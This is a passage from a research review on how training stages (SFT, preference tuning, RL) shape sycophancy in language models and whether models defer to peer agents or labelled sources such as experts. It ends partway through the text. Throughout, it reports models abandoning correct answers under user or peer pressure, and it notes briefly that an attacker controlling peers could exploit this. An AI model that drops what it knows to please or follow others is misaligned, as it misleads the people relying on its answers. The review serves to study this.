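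Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the earlier Olmo 2. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", naming a wrong option, the model abandoned all of its firmest answers at every stage from SFT onwards, so DPO could not have raised that rate. When the user objected without naming an alternative, the rate rose after SFT, again after DPO and again in the released model, even though each stage also increased the model's confidence in its original answers.

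When peers all name the same wrong option, their agreement resembles the first kind of objection more than the second. So if Olmo 3 responds to peers as Olmo 2 responds to users, SFT may leave little room for preference tuning to increase its deference.

### Opinions and advice

The stages had different effects on questions with no correct answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tests opinions by having a user describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports on a topic in politics, philosophy or language research. A model that takes the user's side half the time is neutral. For advice, the paper uses ELEPHANT, which scores whether a response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. Higher scores on both tests mean more agreement or accommodation.

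| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice, Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

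Most of the increase on the advice test had happened by the end of SFT, and preference tuning then changed the score by no more than 4 points. Part of the increase is probably politeness, since an assistant that learns to open with a sympathetic sentence will score higher for validation even if it is no easier to talk out of an answer. The base models already had a strong tendency to accept a user's premise, which is closer to deference than validation is.

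DPO raised Tülu 3's rate of agreement on opinions by 7.2 points, mostly on philosophy questions, but lowered its rate of giving way on facts by 5.8 points. Averaging the two changes would suggest that DPO had almost no effect. Shapira and colleagues' theory allows for such opposite effects, because a reward can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

In Olmo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 13.9 points between the SFT checkpoint and the released model. DPO accounts for only 2.2 of those points, and the RLVR stage that followed accounts for the other 11.7. A researcher who compared only the SFT checkpoint and the released model could easily have attributed the whole increase to preference tuning.

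*Don't Blame The Preferences* reports that every SFT checkpoint reaches at least 92 per cent of the model's score after preference tuning. This figure can understate the contribution of preference tuning because it includes agreement already present in the base model. On Tülu 3's opinion scores, the base model alone reaches 78 per cent of its score after DPO. DPO added more than a third of the 19.9 points gained between the base and DPO checkpoints.

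Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. These results suggest that preference tuning plays a smaller and less consistent role than in the usual explanation, but they don't rule out a sizeable effect in a particular model.

### The same rate on different questions

Preference tuning can change which questions a model defers on without changing how often it defers overall. For example, a hypothetical model might defer to its peers on 30 of 100 questions after SFT and on 30 after DPO, with only 10 questions in both sets. DPO would then have made the model more deferential on 20 questions and less deferential on 20 others.

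Huang and Cai looked for changes of this kind in 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. Most of their questions ask for a verdict on a short moral account. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves, using "wrong" in one run and "acceptable" in another, so every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then disagrees, and the model gives a second verdict. Their measure of giving way is

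P(switch | user disagrees) − P(switch | user makes a neutral remark).

A switch may correct a wrong verdict as easily as it replaces a right one, so this measures how much the user influences the model's verdict, not how much accuracy the model loses.

In most lineages, models already gave way before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when the developers introduced data that contained instructions. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. The median change between the base and the released model was 0.11, in either direction. Olmo 3 7B has two main released versions, an ordinary assistant and a "Think" version that reasons before answering. Both started from the same base and went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but this training made the ordinary assistant give way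 less and the Think version give way more.

The direction of the change can also depend on the kind of question. The ordinary Olmo 3 7B assistant gave way less than its base model on moral accounts but more on factual claims, where the measure rose from 0.39 to 0.50. In Tülu 3, the factual measure rose from 0.06 to 0.12 in the 8B model but fell from 0.20 to 0.13 in the 70B model. These figures compare the base model with the released model, so they don't isolate the effect of DPO.

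To learn when a model acquires its particular weak spots, Huang and Cai used each earlier checkpoint to predict which questions the released model would give way on most. Some questions change easily with no pressure at all, so they first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's behaviour without pressure. They then added its response to pressure and calculated how much of the error disappeared:

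I = 1 − (error using both) / (error using only behaviour without pressure).

A value of 1 means that the earlier checkpoint's response to pressure predicts the rest of the pattern perfectly, and 0 means that it adds nothing to the prediction. The table covers moral accounts on which the user states the opposite opinion. The last column uses the assistant that predicts best among those trained differently from the same base model.

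| Released model | Base | Own SFT checkpoint | Own DPO checkpoint | Another assistant from the same base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

A DPO checkpoint naturally resembles the released model because only one training stage separates them. But the gap between the SFT and DPO columns shows that DPO substantially changed where Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct were vulnerable. On factual claims, a version of the measure covering all the user's messages rose from 0.46 to 0.76 for Tülu 3 8B. DPO made little difference to the Think model, whose SFT checkpoint already predicted almost the whole pattern.

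The base model predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the corresponding pattern in five models from Olmo 3's RL-Zero branch, which skips SFT and DPO. This is far more than it predicted for the ordinary assistant, which fits the idea that SFT and DPO normally rewrite this pattern.

Two assistants built on the same base model can be vulnerable to disagreement on different questions. When a user disagreed with the verdict on the peanut cookies, the chance that the assistant switched its answer rose from 12 to 94 per cent in Hermes 3, a third-party assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 49 to 60 per cent in Meta's own assistant. Researchers who run a peer experiment on several checkpoints should compare individual questions as well as averages, because large effects of preference tuning on individual questions could cancel out in the average.

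### Changing only the preference data

The studies above observe training stages that developers had already designed. Blank and colleagues instead changed the preference data and kept the starting model the same, which gives much better evidence of causation.

The study began with the 260,000 pairs of responses that Olmo 3's developers used for DPO. In nearly half of the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Nobody compared these responses, because the developers assumed the larger model's answer would be better. For a similar number of pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs were longer conversations.

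Training the SFT checkpoint only on the pairs from the two Qwen models raised its rate of giving way from 12 to 35 per cent. When the same prompts and responses were used with the labels swapped, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. Training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

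This is strong evidence that preference tuning can make a model give way more often, but it doesn't show that anyone rewarded the model for agreeing. Only 4 per cent of the dataset consisted of conversations with more than one turn, and a search found 11 examples in which a user corrected a fact. In those examples, both the chosen and rejected responses did what the user asked.

Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the responses. Qwen3-32B gave way to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO behaves as if each response y had a reward

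r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before DPO and β is a constant. If model C wrote every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)).

Anything that C is more likely to write than R therefore gets a positive reward, whether or not it improves the response. Blank and colleagues approximate the reward for giving way as the log of the ratio between the two models' rates, which is ln 22.5, or about 3.1. Swapping the labels changes the reward to −3.1.

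To test the idea, the researchers trained 15 models on responses from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in how often the trained models gave way. But larger models tended to give way more often, so writers that differed greatly in how often they gave way often differed greatly in ability too. The 15 models alone can't show which difference mattered. The approximation also doesn't explain how a model learns to give way from data in which almost nobody objects. The researchers' best explanation is that many examples each carry a faint trace of the writer's habits. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious training pairs made little difference.

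The near-zero rate after swapping the labels may not reflect good judgement, because the user is wrong in every question of this test. A model that had learned to ignore objections would score as well as one that considered and rejected them.

The researchers kept Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint and DPO prompts but had the two Qwen models write new chosen and rejected responses. DPO on this new data more than doubled the rate of giving way, whereas DPO on the official data had slightly reduced it. The effect of preference tuning therefore depends on who wrote the responses and how the developers chose between them.

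In the Qwen experiment, preference tuning caused the change through an assumption that larger models write better answers. Raters' liking for agreement was not the cause, so asking them to stop favouring agreement would not have fixed the problem.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning deserves the blame

*Don't Blame The Preferences* also examined the training data for each stage. It found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then scored samples of the training data by how strongly they pointed that way. SFT and preference data had broadly similar average scores, but SFT exposed the models to 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. The paper concludes that SFT probably exposes models to the most sycophancy.

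Counting examples is a poor way to compare the two stages, because DPO learns from the contrast between two responses. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell from 35 to 0.6 per cent, even though the number of examples and their text stayed the same. Ordinary SFT on the chosen responses from the full dataset raised the rate by less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from a contrast raised it at least as much as DPO.

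*Don't Blame The Preferences* also found that chosen responses in the preference data pointed further in the direction of agreement than rejected ones in all three model families. The researchers derived this direction from questions about opinions, so it is reasonable that this result fits Tülu 3's increased agreement with users' opinions after DPO. The finding would have been a misleading guide to Tülu 3's factual answers, where the model gave way less.

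Preference tuning can also affect a model before its own preference stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that preference-tuned frontier models wrote much of the SFT data in these families. A new model trained on their responses may copy a tendency to defer that came from their preference tuning. Its SFT checkpoint would then already show the behaviour in full, and its own DPO stage would appear to add nothing.

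An SFT checkpoint is therefore a good control for the effect of a model's own preference stage, but a poor one for the effect of preference tuning on training data in general. Testing the broader effect would require two SFT models trained on the same prompts, one with responses from preference-tuned models and the other with responses from people or from models that were never preference-tuned. The second model would also need a base model pretrained on little assistant-style text.

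### What must hold for peers

In all of these stage-by-stage tests, a user talks to the model. The results apply to peer agents only if the model responds to their statements much as it does to a user's, and if each training stage changes both responses in the same direction.

The closest evidence comes from Yao and colleagues, who varied the source of a suggested answer. The user might give their own opinion, or report what a professor or a stranger had said. The base models already ranked these sources in much the same order as the released models trained from them. The order agreed in 196 of 200 cases, across five pairs of base and released models, four datasets and ten pairwise comparisons of suggestions.

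Later training increased the weight models gave to the professor's answer and the user's own opinion. In the released versions of Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, each moved the model two to four logits more than a sentence that merely mentioned the option, compared with roughly one logit more in the base models. A logit is a unit of log-odds, so two logits multiply the odds of the suggested answer by about 7, and four by about 55. This looks like some support for the idea that training a model to trust users also makes it trust other people, although the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the later training stages.

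After SFT, a professor's answer passed on by the user had no more influence on Tülu 3 than a mere mention, but the effect returned to around its earlier level in later checkpoints. Meanwhile, DPO made the model less likely to drop an answer when a user objected. Deference to a third party can therefore rise while deference to an objecting user falls. A model may also treat a professor's opinion relayed by the user differently from another model's answer.

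It also matters whether the model hears from others before or after there is an answer to defend. SycEval and Blank and colleagues' test start with an answer that the model then has to defend, as does Huang and Cai's main measure, although they supply the answer themselves. These tests resemble a discussion in which agents answer first and then read each other's replies. They are a poorer guide to what happens when the others speak first, as Zhu and colleagues' majority and Kumarappan and Mujoo's jury do.

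Two models that Blank and colleagues trained would allow a direct test. Both started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same prompts and responses, with only the labels swapped, but they gave way to users at rates of 35 and 0.6 per cent. Researchers could show both models the same wrong answers from peer agents on questions that both answer correctly alone. If the first model followed the peers much more often, preference data would have changed deference to peers. If both followed them equally often, the difference in how they treat users would not have carried over to peers. The test would also need questions on which the peers are right and the model is wrong, because the second model may have learned to ignore everyone.

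## Whether models treat peers' answers as evidence

If a model defers because it treats its peers' answers as evidence, it should defer more when it is less sure of its own answer, when its peers are more independent and, where it can tell, when they are right. Four studies from 2026 test parts of this prediction. None includes a base model, so they cannot show which stage of training causes the deference.

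### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. On 2,500 multiple-choice questions, they compared unanimous groups of six peers with a mixed baseline, in which three peers give the right answer and the rest are split among three wrong ones. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Right answers lost, mixed peers | Right answers lost, all peers wrong | Wrong answers corrected, mixed peers | Wrong answers corrected, all peers right |
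|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| All four | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

Overall, peers who agreed on a wrong answer raised harmful revision by 47.3 points, while peers who agreed on the right answer raised beneficial revision by only 18.8. Right peers had the larger effect on Mistral, raising beneficial revision by 15.5 points, while wrong peers raised harmful revision by 9.6. Qwen followed almost any unanimous group, although it had yielded to Kumarappan and Mujoo's named jury on only 8.3 per cent of questions.

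The difficulty of the questions that models first got wrong probably doesn't explain why right peers had a smaller effect. The peers gave only letters, not arguments that a model might fail to follow, and Zhu and colleagues' results on confidence suggest that a letter should sway a less confident model more. Difficulty should therefore have made the wrong answers easier to change, unless the models were confidently wrong.

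The choice of baseline explains more. In the mixed condition, the right answer already has the most votes, leading each wrong answer by two on a question with four options. Six right peers extend that lead to six, a change of four votes, while six peers who agree on a wrong answer turn it into a deficit of six, a change of eight. If every vote multiplies the odds by the same factor, the wrong peers should have twice the effect on the log-odds.

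Qu and colleagues estimate that unanimous wrong peers multiplied the odds of a harmful revision by 28.5, while unanimous right peers multiplied the odds of a beneficial one by 5.2. They describe the first effect as five times larger, but on the log-odds scale the effects are 3.35 and 1.65, a ratio of about two. A model that only counted votes would show much the same asymmetry, without any special weakness for wrong answers. The match is probably partly luck, since the estimates pool four very different models.

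A fairer comparison of right and wrong peers uses the same questions for both, which is possible for questions the models first got wrong. When all six peers gave the right answer, the models adopted it 52.7 per cent of the time. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it 56.8 per cent of the time, even though the peers sometimes gave the model's own first answer, so it could not switch. A model with partial knowledge should adopt the right answer more often than a randomly chosen wrong one. These models did not, which is better evidence of poor updating than the difference between 47.3 and 18.8 points.

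Qu and colleagues also gave some peers titles such as "team leader". One title in a mixed group raised harmful revision from 15.6 to 20.6 per cent and lowered beneficial revision from 32.7 to 30.4 per cent. In another test, one to five of the six peers had titles and gave one answer, while the rest gave the opposing answer. With five titled peers instead of one, models switched to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often when it was right and 28 points more often when it was wrong. But the number of peers giving that answer also rose from one to five, so the number of votes could explain the whole increase.

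### Resistance and receptivity

Hussain and Nielbo test 23 models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They measure a model's *resistance*, the share of its right answers that it keeps when all its peers give the same wrong answer. They also measure its *receptivity*, the share of its wrong answers that it corrects when all its peers give the right answer.

On MMLU, the models' average resistance was 74.9 per cent and their average receptivity 59.6 per cent. They therefore changed their answers far more often when peers were right than when peers were wrong, the opposite of the pattern in Qu and colleagues' smaller models. Model size may have contributed to this difference. The prompt may have too, because Hussain and Nielbo's models could not see their first answer, which may have made a wrong one easier to give up.

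Both measures also depend on how much the models know. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, resistance was 41.1 per cent and receptivity was 70.0 per cent. On SimpleQA, where models must recall a fact without answer options, resistance was 17.8 per cent and receptivity was 94.3 per cent. This pattern is sensible because a model with little evidence of its own should rely more on its peers, although the models gave up most of the SimpleQA answers they had right.

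Hussain and Nielbo then tried six ways of reducing conformity. The table gives their MMLU results in per cent and adds the sum of the two measures. A model that followed its peers at the same rate on every question would have a sum of about 100. The amount above 100 shows how much more often a model follows right peers than wrong ones.

| Change to the prompt | Resistance | Receptivity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
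| None | 74.9 | 59.6 | 134.5 |
| One peer gives a different wrong answer | 76.4 | 55.9 | 132.3 |
| Ignore how the peers framed their answers | 80.0 | 53.8 | 133.8 |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | 79.4 | 50.1 | 129.5 |
| Switch only for a specific reason | 79.8 | 48.9 | 128.7 |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8 | 44.3 | 127.1 |
| Reason step by step before answering | 77.5 | 61.8 | 139.3 |

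Every change except step-by-step reasoning increased resistance but reduced receptivity. When the two measures are plotted against each other, these results fall close to a single downward line, which Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. They hoped that telling models to switch answers only for a specific reason would improve both measures, but that result fell along the same line.

The trade-off between resistance and receptivity arises because a model can weigh a peer's bare answer only against its own confidence, so an instruction to stand firm makes it keep more of both its right and its wrong answers. In an invented example, a model holds 60 of its 100 right answers with high confidence, 25 with medium and 15 with low. For its 100 wrong answers, the split is 20, 30 and 50. If it gives way when its confidence is medium or low, it keeps 60 per cent of its right answers (its resistance)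 and gives up 80 per cent of its wrong ones (its receptivity). If an instruction makes it give way only when its confidence is low, its resistance rises to 85 per cent, but its receptivity falls to 50 per cent.

Qu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their smaller models. When the models were asked to reflect once more after answering, harmful revision fell from 63.9 to 41.2 per cent when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but beneficial revision also fell, from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent, when peers unanimously gave the right one.

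Reasoning can improve both resistance and receptivity because it gives the model information that did not come from its peers. On 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It had no clear effect on the other 37 subjects, which rely on recall. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the MMLU subjects only after noticing the pattern, though a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way.

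In Qu and colleagues' experiments, step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful revision to 36.5 per cent but also reduced beneficial revision to 32.5 per cent. They suggest that the models were more likely to keep their first answers, right or wrong, because their initial reasoning stayed in the conversation.

Extra resistance is worth having only if the model meets enough wrong peers. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) expresses a model's accuracy after it has seen its peers as

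p_c · R + p_i · U,

where p_c and p_i are the shares of questions it first got right and wrong, R is the share of right answers it keeps, and U is the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy fell in that study because models lost right answers at a higher rate than they corrected wrong ones, and typically had more right answers to lose.

In a real group, the result also depends on how often the peers are right. Hussain and Nielbo's instruction to reconsider raises resistance by 7.9 points but lowers receptivity by 15.3, so it helps overall only if the model is right when its peers are unanimously wrong at least about twice as often as it is wrong when they are unanimously right. If a model and four peers each answered four-option questions independently and were right 70 per cent of the time, with errors spread evenly, the model would be right against four peers who share a wrong answer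 on about 0.02 per cent of questions. It would be wrong against four right peers on about 7 per cent, so the instruction would do more harm than good. Shared mistakes narrow the gap between these two rates, and an attacker who controls the peers can reverse it.

These two measures would help separate two possible effects of preference tuning, which a rate measured only against wrong peers can't do. If DPO only made a model more willing to defer to peers, its resistance should fall and its receptivity should rise. If DPO also made the model worse at using what it knows, the sum of the two measures should fall as well.

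### Answers that change without peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many answers change when a model is simply asked again, which neither of the studies above did. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy reconsidered its answer in three separate runs: once alone, once after seeing the other four answers, and once after seeing those answers and the reasoning behind them.

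This produced 5,200 cases. The table sorts the changed answers by the least information needed to change them and shows the direction of the changes in each row. All figures are percentages.

| What changed the answer | Share of all cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0 | 23.5 | 37.8 | 38.7 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 18.5 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 32.9 |
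| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 9.4 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 35.9 |

In another 32.4 per cent of cases the answer never changed, and the remaining few fit none of these categories. Reconsidering without seeing peers' answers was the largest source of change. Of the answers that changed when a copy saw its peers' answers, 55.1 per cent also changed when it did not.

These questions are atypical because copies of the same model had already disagreed about them. On all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 per cent when asked to reconsider. "Reconsider" may imply that the answer is wrong, so some of the changes it prompted could be deference to the user. If so, subtracting them would hide part of the effect that preference tuning is supposed to have.

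Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers when reconsidering alone. On MMLU-Pro questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 per cent. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8 per cent when it saw its peers' answers, so subtracting the rate without peers would give a negative estimate of the peers' influence. Hao and colleagues avoid this by checking each case separately, although an unstable answer can still stay the same through one round of reconsideration by chance.

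### Arguments with no content

If models weigh what their peers say, adding an argument that doesn't help solve the question should make a peer's answer only slightly more persuasive. Hao and colleagues tested this with a single peer who supported a wrong answer in one of four ways. In the prompt, they told the model that it had previously given the right answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, as a percentage.

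| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and general text that does not solve the question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o was more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer when it came with the empty text than when it came with a bare claim of correctness. DeepSeek was less likely to, and Qwen was hardly affected. DeepSeek's response is the most sensible, since a peer who writes at length without addressing the question gives some reason for doubt. GPT-4o seems to be swayed by anything that resembles an argument, but the effect may be small, since empty text raised adoption by only about 2 points in two further tests with different materials.

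Specific wrong arguments persuaded all three models more often than empty text did. This is consistent with the models treating arguments as evidence, though the specific arguments were also about 100 tokens longer. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are much higher than they would be in an ordinary discussion.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of what peers say from the effect of extra text. They ran groups of ten copies of a small tuned model for three rounds. In the debate condition, each copy read its nine peers' reasoning about the question. In the noise condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in the self-correction condition, it revised its answer without peers.

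On hard MMLU questions, the copies' final answers matched the most common peer answer 70 to 86 per cent of the time in debates. When the copies read unrelated reasoning instead, the figure was 24 to 25 per cent, about chance for four options. The models apparently don't adopt whatever letter appears in the extra text, but this is a weak test of copying because the unrelated texts may have contained several different letters instead of one repeated letter.

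Bertalanič and Fortuna call the rate in debates "modal sycophancy", but much of it probably reflects agreement that already existed. On average, 87.2 per cent of the Qwen2.5-7B copies in a group gave the same answer before reading each other's responses. Comparing final agreement after debate with final agreement after self-correction gives a better measure of the peers' effect. Agreement among the Qwen copies was 90.1 per cent after debate and 81.7 per cent after self-correction. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 79.6 and 64.0, and for Ministral-3-8B they were 83.5 and 84.1. Ministral's copies agreed no more after debate than after self-correction, even though the model's "modal sycophancy" rate was 80.5 per cent.

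Extra text can also lower accuracy even when it is unrelated to the problem. On hard arithmetic problems, groups of Ministral copies were right 48.3 per cent of the time after self-correction, 31.3 per cent after reading unrelated reasoning and 20.7 per cent after debate. More than half of the drop between self-correction and debate therefore also occurred with unrelated reasoning. This effect isn't general. Unrelated reasoning slightly improved Qwen's results on the same kind of problem, perhaps because it included useful arithmetic steps.

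Bertalanič and Fortuna blame RLHF for the conformity they found, but they tested only Instruct models, so their results cannot support this claim.

### How far a Bayesian would move

None of these four studies calculates how much a Bayesian would update on the peers' answers, and none varies whether the peers are independent. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* uses a Bayesian standard but focuses on cases where the evidence is evenly balanced. Hao and colleagues' data allow a rougher comparison because they show how GPT-4o's accuracy varied with the number of peers that agreed with it.

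The table covers cases in which GPT-4o kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, and in which that answer or at least one peer's was right. The peers gave only their answers. The share of cases in which GPT-4o was already right is calculated from the counts Hao and colleagues report.

| Peers who agree with GPT-4o | GPT-4o already right (%) | Leaves a right answer for a peer's wrong one (%) | Leaves a wrong answer for a peer's right one (%) |
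|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 36 | 68.4 | 60.1 |
| 1 of 4 | 52 | 41.6 | 47.9 |
| 2 of 4 | 59 | 22.4 | 34.0 |
| 3 of 4 | 74 | 6.3 | 18.9 |

GPT-4o deferred to its peers most often when its answer had the least support from them, which is also when it was least likely to be right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found a similar pattern in debates, where agents abandoned correct answers most often when no peer shared them, and interpreted it as strong preliminary evidence of social influence. But peer support is also evidence that an answer is right, so a Bayesian agent would show the same pattern.

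Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o usually gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones when both had equal support. After adjusting for the number of supporters, it switched from a wrong answer to a peer's right one 33.1 per cent of the time, and from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 24.4 per cent of the time. This is modest evidence that GPT-4o uses its own knowledge as well as the votes. When no peer shared its answer, however, it gave up right answers at least as readily as wrong ones, and when it could also read its peers' reasoning, it gave up 95.9 per cent of its right answers.

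The peers in this experiment were copies of GPT-4o, so if four copies disagree with a fifth, the fifth has probably given an answer that is unusual for GPT-4o. Adopting the majority's answer is then much like asking one model five times and taking its most common reply. This can be a sensible way to reduce random errors, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that GPT-4o usually makes.

Hussain and Nielbo tell the model only that four other AI assistants answered the question. A model that took these to be copies that always give the same answer should respond to four as it would to one. But one wrong peer overturned 11.2 per cent of correct MMLU answers and four overturned 22.8 per cent, so the models gave the additional votes some weight. Whether they gave them too much depends on how often the assistants make the same mistakes, which the models weren't told.

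A direct test would be to give a model the same four answers in two prompts, one saying that they came from unrelated models and the other that they came from a single model run four times. A model that treats the answers as evidence should switch its own answer more often in the first case, while a model that just copies should switch equally often in both.

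## Whether it matters who is said to be speaking

Researchers can change the label attached to a peer's answer while keeping the answer and the number of times it appears the same. If a model switches to that answer more often when it is attributed to "a domain expert" than to "a friend", the label must be responsible. A model that only copied the answer would switch equally often under both labels.

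Approval-seeking should make a model defer most to the user, and perhaps to people more than to machines. Imitation should make it defer to bosses and experts. Updating on evidence should make it defer to whoever is most likely to be right.

### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj gave four tuned models yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, which tests reading comprehension, StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, and ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements. The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. They added a line to the prompt saying that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right about half the time and came without reasons.

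The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models answered wrongly. The first column gives the range across the four models, and the other columns cover cases in which nine sources all gave the wrong answer.

| Dataset | No sources | Nine other models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10.3–12.3 | 16.0 | 36.5 |
| StrategyQA | 3.7–11.3 | 15.5 | 39.0 |
| ETHICS | 13.3–38.3 | 38.7 | 63.9 |

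On BoolQ, nine models that agreed on a wrong answer raised the error rate by only about 4 to 6 points, so the tested models deferred little to peer agents there. Nine friends had almost the same effect, but the tested models deferred far more to experts.

For Llama on BoolQ, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far nine sources with a wrong answer shifted the log-odds towards it. The average shift was 7.97 for experts, 3.70 for other models and 2.31 for friends. If the sources answer independently and each is right with probability q, Bayes' rule gives a shift of

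9 · ln(q / (1 − q)).

Solving for q gives 71 per cent for experts, 60 per cent for models and 56 per cent for friends. On this interpretation, Llama's implied estimate of the experts' accuracy was rather low for a reading-comprehension question. But if Llama treated the nine experts as a single source, the same shift would imply an estimate above 99.9 per cent. We can't tell from the size of the shift whether Llama trusted experts too much unless we know how independent it took them to be.

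Bajaj and Tiganj argue that the differences reflect sensitivity to labels rather than to reliability, because the reported answers were random. The models had no access to that information, however, so giving experts more weight was reasonable.

In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. When the tested models changed their original answer, they sided with a human expert 81 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, but with a friend only 28 to 40 per cent of the time. This counts against the idea that preference tuning teaches models to please people in general. The example prompt puts the language model's answer last, which may explain some of the preference for a model over a friend, but answer order doesn't explain why the tested models sided with experts so much more often than with friends.

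Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that preference tuning contributes to the effect, but they did not test this. Doing so would have required earlier checkpoints. A general habit of deferring to the prompt would not explain their main result, because that habit should apply to friends as much as to experts.

The prompts never state the user's own opinion, but they include lines like "I asked 9 domain experts". Someone who consults nine experts probably believes them, so a model trained to agree with users might side with the experts for that reason. The preference for experts could therefore come from approval-seeking, imitation or updating on evidence.

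### Experts in the wrong field

The word "expert" suggests both high status and a good chance of being right. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) partly separated the two by varying the expert's field. GPT-4o-mini first answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw one peer's answer with a short description of the peer. The peer always chose the option the model had ranked second. The table shows how often the model changed its answer, in per cent.

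| Description of the peer | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 58 |
| Expert in the question's field | 55 | 72 |
| Expert in another field | 48 | 46 |
| Employer | 57 | 71 |
| Employee | 53 | 71 |

On GPQA-Diamond, a peer described as an expert in the right field changed models' answers 26 points more often than one described as an expert in the wrong field. The wrong-field expert was even less persuasive than a peer with no description. A general respect for experts can't explain the 26-point gap, because both peers were described as experts. Rank made much less difference. Employers changed answers 4 points more often than employees on MMLU-Pro and equally often on GPQA-Diamond.

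On two sets of opinion questions, employers were slightly less persuasive than employees. If the model followed rank for its own sake, we might expect rank to matter at least as much on these questions as on questions with a right answer. But people also pay less attention to experts outside their field, so these results are stronger evidence against simple deference to status than against imitation of human behavior.

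Cho and colleagues conclude that whether a model switches its answer depends mainly on the gap between its confidence in itself and its "perceived confidence" in the peer. They measure perceived confidence as the probability the model assigned to the peer's answer before seeing it, so it can be high even if the peer says nothing about how sure it is.

Across factual and opinion questions, the model changed 48 per cent of its answers when an undescribed peer gave the model's second choice, 29 per cent when the peer gave the model's least likely option, and only 3 per cent when the peer agreed with it. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, but so does any fixed amount of pressure to agree with the peer. On MMLU-Pro, 51 per cent of answers changed when the peer gave the model's second choice, but accuracy fell only from 45 to 41 per cent.

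### Senior and junior agents

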